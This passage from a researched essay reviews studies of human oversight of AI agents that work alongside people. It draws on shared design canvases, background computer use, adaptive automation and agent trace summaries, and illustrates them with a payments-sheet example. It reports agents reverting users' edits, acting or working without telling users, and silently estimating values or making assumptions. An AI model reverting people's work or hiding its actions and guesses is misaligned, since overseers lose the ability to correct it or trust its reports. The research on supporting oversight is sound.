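| Medium | +9.9 milliseconds |
| High | +4.5 milliseconds |

Lower figures indicate a stronger sense of agency. Coyle and colleagues had expected it to weaken gradually, but it stayed strong with mild help and dropped when the help increased from mild to medium. Participants' comments suggest they had noticed the mild help and still felt in control.

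The difference between mild and medium help was statistically significant, but the point at which the drop occurs probably depends on the program. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 71 to 86 milliseconds. Bergström and colleagues (2022) caution that objective measures like this one and people's own ratings may measure different kinds of control. The program was very unlikely to misread which target a person wanted, so the experiment can't show how people experience its mistakes.

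Blending may also weaken the sense of agency because, when an agent shares the pointer, the same hand movement has different effects at different moments. Limerick and colleagues' review of human-computer interaction research, *The experience of agency in HCI*, reports that the sense of agency depends partly on the statistical relationship between actions and their effects.

A strong sense of agency isn't always good for oversight. An officer who feels that they entered a number themselves may see no reason to check it, even if the agent steered the pointer to the wrong row. An officer who blames the agent for their own slip may waste time looking for a fault in it. The pointing experiment tested neither case. A record of who changed each cell would settle afterwards who made the error, but somebody would have to check it.

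### A second pointer

With two pointers, the officer's mouse moves only the officer's pointer, and the agent's pointer shows which cell the agent is working on, so it is clear who moved what. It is less certain that the agent's pointer helps people follow its work, since awareness ratings for Codellaborator were not significantly higher than for the version without a pointer.

In *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a short opinion piece in a text editor with an AI agent that suggested changes and comments. For a third of them, the agent made suggestions on request. For another third, it made suggestions as they wrote. For the rest, it also moved a cursor through the text and typed its suggestions one character at a time. Everyone then tried the other two versions on shorter pieces.

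Some participants found the agent's cursor useful for dividing up the work. One could see that the agent was busy in one section and keep writing in another. Others found the cursor distracting or felt watched. One stopped mid-sentence to see what the agent would do, and another felt pressure to type faster because something seemed to be chasing their cursor.

On a questionnaire about the agent as a partner, the version that worked on request averaged 76.3. The version that made unprompted suggestions averaged 64.7 without a cursor and 77.4 with one, a difference just short of statistical significance. The study did not test whether the cursor helped anyone catch a bad suggestion. The agent could change the text only if the writer accepted the change, so the two could not overwrite each other.

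Much of the writing agent's cursor movement was only for display. The agent's model received the text from the program, while the cursor drifted, jittered and jumped according to rules that imitated human editors. Participants still took the movement as a sign that the agent was reading, and one was more receptive to suggestions that seemed to have taken some effort. People have some reason to treat a pointer as a sign of attention. *PointAloud* (2026), which presents a design tool that follows the user's pointer and speech, cites evidence that a person's pointer can indicate what they are attending to about as accurately as eye tracking.

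In the payments sheet, a pointer that drifted over every invoice could be dangerous because it would suggest that the agent had checked each account number, even if the agent had only compared the amounts. The pointer should go only to items the agent is reading or changing.

People also like pointers that give advice without editing the work. In a study of 220 people planning a budget, Prasongpongchai, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025, *Talk to the Hand*) tested a chatbot that appeared as an extra pointer. It commented on people's actions without being asked and pointed to relevant parts of the screen. Compared with a conventional chat log that waited for questions, it made the task less taxing and more satisfying, and participants came up with more budget categories. These are good reasons to use a pointer for explanations, but they don't show that one helps people supervise an agent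 that can edit.

### When the agent undoes the person's edit

Separate pointers don't settle what happens when the user and the agent change the same thing. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with professional designers who shared a canvas with an AI agent in Figma, a design program.

In Study 1, ten designers made a section of a web page in 15 minutes and a whole page in 25. They gave the agent spoken instructions and could click on an object to show what they meant. The agent worked in cycles, each time choosing from 38 Figma operations, carrying out its choices on the visible canvas and comparing the result with its plan. A small floating character showed where the agent was working.

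All ten designers said they felt they were working with the agent, and all could anticipate its next steps. While it was still working, five noticed that it had misunderstood the task, and four realised that their own instructions had been unclear. One said, "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening." Thinking Machines expects these benefits from working side by side.

But the agent tracked changes to the canvas without recording who had made them, so it sometimes misinterpreted or reverted a designer's edit. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent worked and saved their ideas for the interview. Others held back because their experience with earlier agents led them to expect that an interruption would derail the work.

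The same thing could happen in the payments sheet. The officer phones a supplier and corrects an amount from 1,200 to 1,300. The agent compares the row with the purchase order, finds a mismatch and changes it back to 1,200. The wrong amount then goes to the bank, even though the officer corrected it in time. If this happens often, the officer may wait until the agent has finished before making corrections.

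### How CLEO responds to an edit

For Study 2, Son and colleagues built a second agent, CLEO, that distinguishes its own changes from the user's. It handles an edit in three steps:

1. At the start of a request, CLEO compares the canvas with how it looked when the agent last stopped. Any difference must be the user's work.
2. During the work, it compares what its own operations should have produced with what is now on the canvas. If it made a button blue and the button is now green, the user has changed it.
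3. It then decides whether to change its plan. Its instructions are to keep exactly the same plan in most cases, and to update it only if the user's action clearly conflicts with the plan's overall goal or direction. Anything the user has said takes priority, and in case of doubt the plan stays as it is.

A separate instruction forbids CLEO from deleting, reverting or overriding the user's changes unless the user asks it to. However, those changes seldom affect what CLEO does next.

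That combination suits design work better than payments. Suppose the officer corrects an account number that the agent took from a fraudster's email. An agent with CLEO's rules would leave the correction alone, but it could still act on the fraudster's next email, because one changed cell doesn't conflict with the goal of updating bank details. The officer would have to tell it that the sender is suspect. The agent would also leave the officer's typing mistakes alone.

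CLEO can also misjudge who made a change. It receives detailed information only about the top level of objects on the canvas, so it can miss changes to objects nested inside others. Both the attribution and the protection depend on a language model following written instructions. A spreadsheet program could do better by recording the author of every change itself, although it would still have to work out what the change meant.

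Agents that take turns with the user need a similar record. Son and colleagues mention CowPilot, a web agent that lets the user take control partway through a task. When CowPilot resumes, it takes into account what the user did in the meantime.

### What designers did while CLEO worked

Twelve designers with an average of 4.2 years' experience took part in Study 2. They spent 30 minutes designing a missing section of a web portfolio and 40 minutes designing a start-up's page from scratch. On a second day, they watched recordings of their work and explained what they had been doing. The researchers divided the sessions into 255 turns, each covering everything the agent did in response to one request.

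| What the designer did during the turn | Share of turns |
| --- | --- |
| Watched the agent | 70.20% |
| Ignored the agent and did something else | 69.41% |
| Worked directly on the agent's task or output | 33.73% |
| Gave new spoken instructions | 26.67% |
| Stopped the agent | 7.06% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because designers often did several of these things in one turn. In 29.80% of turns they ignored the agent from start to finish.

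The 33.73% figure covers what the researchers call concurrent interaction, which includes editing the same object as the agent, finishing one of its pending jobs, and demonstrating a change by making it. Because it also includes copying unfinished work to use elsewhere, the user and the agent were not always working on the same object.

Designers intervened in 115 of the 255 turns, and they had been watching the agent in all 115. This is partly true by definition, since people can't respond to something they haven't seen. They acted because the agent did poor work in 15.29% of turns and because it misunderstood the task in 10.59%. They also acted because the unfinished work gave them ideas or because they wanted to refine details themselves.

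Designers did not always correct the problems they noticed. Four sometimes left the agent alone because they had their own work to do and correcting it felt like a burden. In signal detection theory, this reluctance to object is distinct from a failure to notice the problem.

The study is good evidence that people will work on a task at the same time as an agent that leaves their edits alone. It is weaker evidence that CLEO's new abilities caused the change, because the two studies had different participants and tasks. Neither study measured how many of the agent's errors the designers missed, and a crooked layout is easier to spot than a wrong digit.

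Some designers wanted to direct the agent by dragging its on-screen character away to make it work elsewhere, or by placing it beside an object that needed attention. Son and colleagues also suggest that an agent could pause when the user's pointer approaches the object it is working on, but they didn't test either idea. They cite a study of Fairy Cursor, another agent in the form of a cursor, on the need to fit the agent's initiative to the user's task and readiness to engage. Google DeepMind has experimented with the person's own pointer instead. In demonstrations from May 2026, described in PC Gamer's *What if behind the pointer, there was an AI model*, a model reads the word, image or code under the pointer.

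### Working in the background

Developers of commercial agents have increasingly avoided conflicts over the pointer by having the agent work in the background. OpenAI added this feature to its coding agent Codex on the Mac in April 2026, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Codex Update Adds Computer Use, Image Generation, and Memory on Mac* (2026). OpenAI's *Codex for almost everything* describes the agent as working "with its own cursor". But according to MacStories' *OpenAI's New Codex App Has the Best 'Computer Use' Feature*, the apps it uses stay behind the user's windows, so the user may not see the second cursor. The open agent Hermes works in the background on Windows and Linux as well, without moving the user's cursor or the keyboard focus, according to Nous Research's *Computer Use*.

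Gangwar (2026) reported in *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* that Claude gained background computer use at the start of September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, on recent versions of macOS Claude leaves the user's pointer and keyboard alone and generally waits if the user is typing. It needs permission for each app, and it asks again the first time in a session that a task requires the full screen. The user can stop it at any point. A setting called "Full control" lets Claude take over the screen instead, so a user who forgets which setting is active could make a mode error.

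Background work prevents the stray Enter and the click on the wrong row, but not every conflict. If the agent changes a supplier list that the officer's payments sheet draws on, the sheet changes too. Anthropic warns that actions in one app can affect others, and that nothing isolates Claude from the user's applications. It also strongly advises against using the feature to manage financial accounts.

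The drawback is that the officer no longer sees the agent's work in passing. Suppose that an officer who shares the sheet with the agent happens to notice 2 of the week's 8 errors, and that a review before four o'clock catches half of the other 6. Three errors then reach the bank. If the agent works in the background, the officer notices none in passing, the review catches 4, and 4 reach the bank. But if collisions in the shared sheet create two more errors a week and the review catches one of them, 4 errors reach the bank under either arrangement.

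The officer probably loses little oversight of account numbers when the agent moves to the background, because someone settling a dispute in row 12 isn't reading the digits in row 40. The loss is greater when the agent has misunderstood the whole job, as when it pastes a column of amounts one row too low. The officer might notice that at a glance if the agent were working in view, much as the designers in Study 1 noticed a misread task before the agent had finished.

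Others object to having the agent work apart from the user at all. The blogger nibzard, in *Beside you*, argues that developers build agents that go off and return with an answer because this is easiest, and that every such run widens the gap between people and their work. *IntentWeave* offers some evidence of how users feel about such designs, from a test with 16 people on a cloud provider's website. Designs that relied heavily on a separate workspace for the agent saved time but made users feel less in control. Small interventions within the page preserved the feeling of control but often didn't help enough. Users were most satisfied with a mixed design that put the agent in a panel beside the page. These results are better evidence of whether people will accept a design than of whether it is safe.

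A company can also keep the agent close to the document without letting it write there. In *DocuTeam* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), several agents discuss a document in threads beside the relevant passages, and the user decides which ideas to bring into the text. Twenty people used it to improve event plans. They sent 46% fewer steering messages and made 39% more changes to the document than with a side panel in which they had to start and steer the discussions themselves. Independent raters also judged their plans more novel, relevant and specific. Participants still had extra information to process, though their overall mental load did not differ significantly.

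An event plan has no single correct answer, so this result doesn't show that people would catch more errors. But the payments sheet could use the same division. The agent would match invoices in the background and put any new account number in a separate column next to the invoice. Only the officer could write in the column that goes to the bank. The agent then couldn't overwrite the officer's work or revert a correction, and the officer would have to visit each row where a supplier's bank details had changed.

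## Changing the agent's share of the work during the task

Giving the agent its own column fixes the division of work for the whole week, whether the officer is fresh or hurried. The agent's share could instead change during the task. In adaptive automation the system makes the change, and in adaptable automation the person does. *What to Automate* (2013) notes that an aircraft autopilot is adaptable because the pilot can adjust its level of automation at any time. A payments agent would be adaptive if it stopped filling in amounts once the officer had approved 60 rows without opening an invoice.

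Researchers proposed adaptive automation largely to manage workload. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping the person's workload within a "proper" range. Automation should do less when there is less work, because people with too little to do also lose track of the situation. On a slow Monday, the agent should give the officer some rows back, even though it could easily do them all.

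### What can trigger a change

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) collects seven papers from a US Navy research programme on combat aircraft. In one, Brian Hilburn and colleagues describe the first four triggers in the table. A fixed schedule is the simplest alternative.

| Trigger | In the payments sheet | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
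| Critical event | The agent stops filling in a supplier's rows when the bank details change | Ignores how busy or alert the officer is |
| Measured performance | The agent does less after the officer misses planted errors | Only as good as the measure |
| Physiological signs | The agent does more when the officer's heart rate suggests overload | Only as good as the measure, and needs a sensor |
| Model of the person | The agent hands back rows when a model predicts that attention has lapsed | Designers can't foresee every situation |
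| Fixed schedule | The officer prepares every fifth batch by hand | Treats every officer and every day alike |

The measure can come from outside the task being reassigned. In 1999 David Kaber and Jennifer Riley showed that performance on a second task could serve as the cue, since people who neglect it probably have no attention to spare. Lagu's *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compared heart rate with performance as a trigger. An office agent could time the officer's replies to suppliers, which is less intrusive than a heart monitor. But an officer who has stopped checking rows will reply promptly, so this measure would detect overload but not complacency.

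### Ten minutes of manual work

The best evidence for handing work back comes from a later experiment with the flight simulation in which people backed up a computer that monitored the gauges. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants completed three 30-minute sessions. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. Another did so only if their monitoring had fallen short of a set standard. In the control groups, the computer monitored the gauges throughout.

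An earlier account in Morrison's collection gives figures for 18 people who were not pilots. In the first 40 minutes with automation, all the groups caught about 35% of the computer's failures. The two groups given the manual spell averaged about 62% after it. In the first ten minutes after the gauges went back to the computer, they caught about 60%, while the control group caught roughly 30%.

The advantage shrank over the remaining 40 minutes. Detection returned to about its original level and then declined at about the same rate as before, so the manual spell only delayed the problem. In a further experiment, participants took over the gauges twice, half an hour apart, in two hours of work. Their overall detection rate was significantly higher after the first manual spell than before it. The researchers suggested that repeated spells might keep people alert indefinitely, though two hours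 is a short test of that.

Experienced pilots caught about 70% of malfunctions when they watched the gauges themselves and about 55% of those the computer missed when it was monitoring. They too improved after a period of manual monitoring, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to untrained volunteers.

The two triggers worked about equally well, but the experiment was a poor comparison of them. The standard in the performance-based group was 57%, and people were catching about 35%, so most of that group presumably fell short and got the same ten minutes as everyone in the scheduled group. A company has little reason to build a complicated trigger before trying a fixed schedule.

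The benefit could be smaller for the payments sheet. Participants who took over the gauges saw how often the gauges went wrong, but an officer who prepares rows by hand sees the invoices again and none of the agent's mistakes. The time scale also differs. If the effect fades within an hour, preparing one whole sheet by hand each month would do almost nothing for the other three, so the officer would need to prepare part of every sheet by hand.

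### What to hand back

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, asked which matters more, how much the automation does or when it is on. Participants ran a simulated control task and watched gauges as a second task. The automation worked at a low, intermediate or high level and was on 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. The researchers also compared these arrangements with fully manual and fully automated control. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports 30 participants.

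The level of automation mostly determined situation awareness and performance on the main task. Performance was best with low-level automation. Intermediate levels gave better awareness, but this didn't improve performance or reduce workload. The share of time the automation was on mostly determined how heavy the work felt and how well people watched the gauges. They watched the gauges better when the automation was on for longer. Combining the best level with the best timing did not produce the best result.

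In this experiment, the gauges were separate work, like the officer's phone calls. The improvement is evidence that automation frees attention for other jobs, but it doesn't show whether people use that attention to check the automation. A company that wants the officer to know what is happening in the sheet should therefore decide what the agent does before adjusting when the agent does it.

Some work is also easier to pass back and forth. Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002), in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, tested students on a simulated air traffic task and turned automation on and off for one stage of the work at a time. The students adapted better when the automated stage was gathering information or carrying out actions than when it was analysis or decision-making. The officer could probably cope with an agent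 that enters amounts only on some days, but one that matches invoices to orders only on some days would be harder to work with. The meta-analysis of 18 experiments found the largest losses from automation when it took over choosing, so the work most worth returning to the officer may also be the hardest to return smoothly.

### What a switch can cost

A person who isn't told about a change may mistake it for a fault. Kaber and colleagues make this point about automation that turns itself on and off without notice. An officer who finds blank amounts may report that the agent has crashed. It is worse if the agent stops checking for duplicate invoices without notifying the officer, because the officer assumes it still does and nobody checks.

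Switching back and forth can itself worsen performance. In one of the experiments Hilburn and colleagues described, people could hand the steering to the computer for two minutes at a time, and did so between three and ten times in 20 minutes. In a first analysis, more switches went with worse performance on all three measures. People who were struggling might have switched more often, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers partly guarded against this by having the computer repeat each person's switching times in a session with somebody else.

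Very long spells can also hurt performance. *Pilot Performance and Preference for Cycles of Automation in Adaptive Function Allocation* reports that pilots steered less well as the cycles grew longer, although their fuel management and monitoring did not suffer.

Work can also return to the officer at a bad moment. A trigger based on missed errors makes this likely, because the officer misses the most errors when busy. At those times, two reasonable aims conflict: a policy meant to restore attention would give the officer more rows, while a policy meant to relieve overload would give the agent more. Changing the division only between batches, and never close to the deadline, avoids the worst of this conflict.

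Who decides when to switch may also matter. In the steering experiment, switching was less disruptive when people controlled the switches themselves. In another experiment, some participants could refuse to take the gauges back and others could not, and neither arrangement showed a clear advantage. Both analyses were preliminary. The officer has to know which rule the company has adopted. Otherwise, if the officer takes over a supplier's rows and the agent later takes them back under its policy, each may leave the last few for the other.

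### Leaving the choice to the person

In *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argue that people should be able to delegate to automation as flexibly as they do to other people. They expect this to improve situation awareness, balance workload and help people use automation where it is appropriate.

Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, separates three decisions a supervisor makes when delegating, beyond simply turning automation up or down: how broad a task to hand over, how much authority to grant, and which resources the subordinate may use. His example is Playbook, an interface for directing uncrewed aircraft. The operator can order an aircraft to fly over a target and let the software plan the flight, or specify the route one waypoint at a time. Different parts of the same task can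 carry different authority, from offering criticism to acting without reporting back.

An officer could use such an interface to hand the agent all of one supplier's rows. The agent could fill in amounts and report afterwards, but it would need approval for any row above £5,000 and could only make recommendations about bank details. The officer could set different terms for the next supplier's rows, and would not be surprised by the change because they had made it themselves.

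*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) describes three experiments in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using ready-made plays, direct control or both. It reports that the flexible interface improved performance. That is encouraging for getting work done with automation, but people can win the game without noticing that a robot has made a subtle mistake.

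When the choice is left to the person, they have to notice that they have stopped following the work before they can decide to take some of it back, and better controls won't remove this weakness. An officer who has stopped opening invoices also stops finding errors, so the agent seems to be doing well and the officer sees less reason to take work back. The flight simulation suggests that something outside the person should sometimes prompt the return, because its control groups didn't recover by themselves even though their job was to catch the computer's failures.

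### When people take control from an AI partner

Software that could predict when a person wants control might offer it at the right time. *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a form of chess in which two partners share each move. One picks the type of piece, such as a knight, and the other decides where it goes. Eight club players, from novice to advanced, chose at every turn which half of the decision to keep and left the other half to an AI of intermediate strength.

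The players switched roles on 133 of the 381 turns analysed. Before a switch, their gaze was spread more widely over the board, and the positions were slightly more critical. They handed over the choice of piece when they faced many options or felt unsure, and kept it when they were protecting something valuable. Only three of the eight players behaved as they had said they would, so asking officers how much control they want may not reveal what they will do.

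Moves after a switch were worse, losing the equivalent of 0.43 pawns on average, compared with 0.33 for other moves. This may be because players tended to switch in harder positions. But choosing a role also took effort, since players had to judge the position and imagine how it would go under each arrangement. The researchers recommend reducing this effort with defaults or prompts.

A program trained on the players' gaze, facial expressions and timing predicted switches with an F1 score of 0.65. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted switches that happened with the share of actual switches that the program predicted. The program's accuracy was 60.5%, or 64.7% with information about the chess position. Players kept their role on about 65% of turns, so always predicting "no switch" would have been right about as often. This comparison is rough because the program made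 a prediction every second and long turns counted more. Even so, the program isn't accurate enough to change an officer's role automatically.

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, collected a larger set of cases, CowCorpus. Twenty people each did 20 web tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, using CowPilot, an agent they could pause or override at any step. In *CowPilot*, the agent's developers, Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025), report case studies on five websites in which people and the agent together completed 95% of tasks, with people taking 15.2% of the steps.

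People stepped in to correct mistakes, to add preferences they hadn't thought to mention, and to get past awkward menus or pages that didn't load. Some took over early because a mistake would have been hard to undo. Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four styles:

- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and then usually finished the task themselves.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and alternated with the agent.
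- Hands-off users let the agent run.
- Collaborative users stepped in earlier, for short spells, and gave control back.

The researchers then trained models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the person would intervene. They report that training raised accuracy by 61 to 63 percentage points, but the untrained models had been right on only 24% and 18% of steps. The best trained model was right on 85.3%. A rule that always predicted no intervention would have been just as accurate, because people intervened in only about 37 of the 251 test steps. The model's scores imply that it flagged 16 steps, 8 of them correctly, and missed the other 29 interventions. It was more useful than the rule, which catches none, but it would be a poor safeguard. Newer models may well predict better.

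Sixteen people then used a version of the agent that asked for help only when a model predicted they would step in. They rated it 36.8% higher, on average, than the original participants had rated CowPilot. The researchers didn't measure whether these users caught more of the agent's mistakes.

Even a perfect predictor of this kind would be a flawed aid to oversight, because it predicts when people do step in, and an officer needs a prompt when they should step in but don't. The researchers left hands-off users out of the training data because those users never intervened. A payments agent built this way would correctly predict that a complacent officer would rarely step in, so it would almost never prompt them.

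### A policy for the payments sheet

The policy below is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It divides the weekly sheet into ten batches of 40 rows. At every level, only the officer can write in the column of account numbers that goes to the bank.

An agent that helps an officer enter amounts can work at three levels, each giving it a larger share of the task. At the lowest level, "suggest", the agent shows an amount and the officer enters it. At the middle level, "ask", the agent enters an amount if the officer approves. At the highest level, "fill", the agent enters an amount and leaves a note. The agent starts at "ask".

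FOR EACH BATCH
  If it is every 5th batch:
    officer prepares it by hand
  Otherwise:
    agent prepares it at the current level
    (in 2 of these batches a week, chosen at random,
     the program plants one error)

AFTER EVERY 10 PLANTED ERRORS
  Officer corrected 5 or fewer: lower the level one step
  Officer corrected 9 or 10:    offer to raise it one step
  Otherwise:                    keep the level

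The level that sets the agent's share of the work should change only after the officer finishes the current batch. On Thursday afternoon, the change should wait for next week's sheet. The old level, the new level and the reason should be announced before the change.

AT ANY TIME
  Officer may lower the level or take back a row.

BEFORE THE SHEET GOES TO THE BANK
  Remove every planted error, caught or not.
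```

The manual batches have the best support, which comes from the flight simulation, but the choice of every fifth batch is a guess. At half a minute a row, the officer needs 80 minutes to read the four batches in between, which is twice the period over which the benefit faded in the simulator. Taking back every third batch would cut this to 40 minutes but would mean preparing 120 rows a week by hand instead of 80. A company could try both intervals and compare the catch rates.

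Lowering the level after missed errors has weaker support. Kaber and Endsley found better awareness at intermediate levels, but not better performance. An officer at the lowest level might also copy the agent's amounts without opening the invoices, in which case the extra typing would achieve nothing.

Using two thresholds reduces the number of level changes caused by chance. Suppose an officer's true catch rate stays at 70%. A single threshold that lowered the level below seven catches out of ten and raised it otherwise would lower it at 35% of reviews and raise it at 65%, so the officer would have to keep adjusting. With thresholds of five and nine, the level falls at 15% of reviews, becomes eligible to rise at another 15%, and otherwise stays the same. The policy still responds to a real decline. An officer who catches 30% of errors would lose a level at about 95% of reviews, compared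 with about 3% for an officer who catches 80%.

These reviews are slow because it takes five weeks to plant ten errors, but planting many more would make the officer more wary than the real job does.

Lowering the agent's level needs no consent because a complacent officer is unlikely to ask for more work. Raising it requires consent so that the agent never gains authority without the officer knowing. The case for announcing changes is mostly common sense. The steering experiment can't show whether warnings help, because one appeared before every switch the computer made.

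Errors planted in a live sheet could remain there if the step that removes them fails, a risk that testing on copies avoids. Any planted account number should therefore be one that the bank's own checks will reject.

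## Showing the person what the agent is doing

An officer who prepares every fifth batch by hand still leaves 320 of the week's 400 rows to the agent. To catch an error in those rows, the officer has to find out what the agent did and why. Most agents provide a trace, a record of their steps, reasons and screenshots. How much it helps depends on what it contains and how much of it a busy person can take in.

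### What the officer needs to know

People who share a screen face a similar problem. *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 2001) examines software that lets two to five people work on the same surface from different computers. It defines workspace awareness as an up-to-date understanding of how another person is interacting with the shared workspace: where they are working, what they are doing and what they will do next. It treats this as a special form of situation awareness, so Endsley's three levels of perceiving, understanding and anticipating apply.

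People around a table can keep track of each other's work with little effort. This is harder on a screen, because computers convey only a fraction of what people see and hear in a room, and the software often doesn't display even the information it has. Gutwin and Greenberg therefore concentrated on getting more information to the person. With an agent, the program can record every click, but the sheet doesn't show how the agent interpreted the job or any searches that found nothing.

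| What the officer needs to know | Level | In the payments sheet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's current step | Perceiving | It is filling in one supplier's amounts |
| Its reading of the goal | Understanding | It takes "ready to pay" to mean that the amount matches the order |
| Its assumptions | Understanding | It assumes that an email from a familiar address is genuine |
| What it looked for and did not find | Understanding | It found no delivery note for row 212 |
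| Its next step | Anticipating | It will mark all the supplier's rows as ready |

An agent's pointer can show its current step but not the rest of its work. Gutwin and Greenberg also note that awareness is a secondary goal, since people keep track of each other to get something else done. The officer wants to finish the sheet, so a display that takes as long to read as the invoices does not help.

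### Agents that keep people in the dark

Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Gym*, built a workspace where a person and an agent could both act at any time. In 150 sessions, 99 people used it to plan trips, analyse data or write literature reviews. The researchers then went through every session looking for the agent's failures, and found failures of communication in 65% of them:

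- In 33%, the agent gave no progress updates or didn't report that it had finished.
- In 29%, it acted without announcing or confirming the action first.
- In 23%, it worked on the task without letting the user know.
- In 14%, it summarised its actions inadequately.

In 40% of sessions, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by repeating a question the user had already answered. It ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models may well communicate better. Shao and colleagues point out that an interface can prevent some of these failures by displaying the agent's actions as they happen, whether or not the model reports them. Despite the failures, users preferred the joint result to an agent's solo work in 66% to 86% of cases, depending on the task. The study did not count how many of the agent's errors users missed.

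### Watching, reading and checking

When an agent displays its actions, people watch, at least for a while. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers using a coding agent on 33 open bugs and feature requests in projects they knew. The developers followed the agent live for 84% of their prompts, and for 23% of prompts this was their only check. When the agent had changed code, they reviewed the diff, which shows the changed lines, 67% of the time. They reviewed its written explanation only 31% of the time.

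Several developers found the explanations too long. One overlooked a link in a long answer and searched the web for it. Developers watched the agent live and, for only 7% of its responses, went back to see which files it had read and what it had searched for. In a payments agent's trace, that record of files and searches would show that the agent had never looked for a delivery note.

These developers had only one task and knew that researchers were observing them, so an officer who also has to answer a phone would probably watch the agent less. Most of the developers were also new to this kind of agent.

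How an agent's work is laid out affects how people check it. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) put the agent's plan into the user's document as a list of steps. Users could edit the steps, take some over, run them one at a time and correct each result before the next step used it. Sixteen researchers tried this design and a chat version, for about 25 minutes each. They spent 54.1% of the chat session and 33.6% of the shared-plan session inspecting output without changing it. The share of time they spent correcting or completing the work was 3.1% with chat and 15.2% with the shared plan.

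Some participants ran single steps to catch up, and two checked a list of papers before letting the agent build on it. Participants may have spent less time inspecting because checking was easier or because they did less of it. The extra time they spent on corrections favours the first explanation, but Feng and colleagues did not measure how many errors participants caught.

### Errors that got past people

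The most direct evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three Microsoft Research studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew about agents. Magentic-UI shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots.

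In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Wrong attempts | An error that got through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items, but the cart held two |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetiser section |
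| Compare annual passes with day tickets for a family's aquarium visits | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated the youth price |

The researchers didn't run the agent alone for comparison, so these figures don't show how much the participants' checking helped. The aquarium task better shows what people notice. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of those three reached the right answer.

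The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people noticed the assumption. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

Some participants saw a problem but did not intervene. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another knew that a recipe was missing but thought five out of six were good enough, which is reasonable for recipes but would not be for supplier payments.

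Eight of the twelve participants wanted to do something else while the agent ran and come back later. A live view is little help to someone who has been away, and participants found the trace long and repetitive. One said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

### Three kinds of summary

For the second study, the researchers prepared three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside those the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct, and could always open the full trace.

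| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification looks best, but the figures for wrong answers rest on small counts of 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display also had its own tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. Participants also spent longer with the specification and consulted the full trace eight times while using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation display. Some felt that a list of requirements was disconnected from what the agent had done.

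On average, people liked the specification best, but those asked which display would help them check an answer ranked the full trace first. One participant valued the specification because it showed what the agent could not find. The other two displays gave this person an impression of confidence "when there really wasn't any".

### A faster check that caught no more errors

In the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement carried a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

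The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. They count 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
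| Confidence, from 1 to 7, when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The interval for speed includes zero, so the time saved may be due to chance. The small gain in accuracy is even less encouraging than it looks, because the published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either interface. The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, as participants using the new interface accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the ordinary trace.

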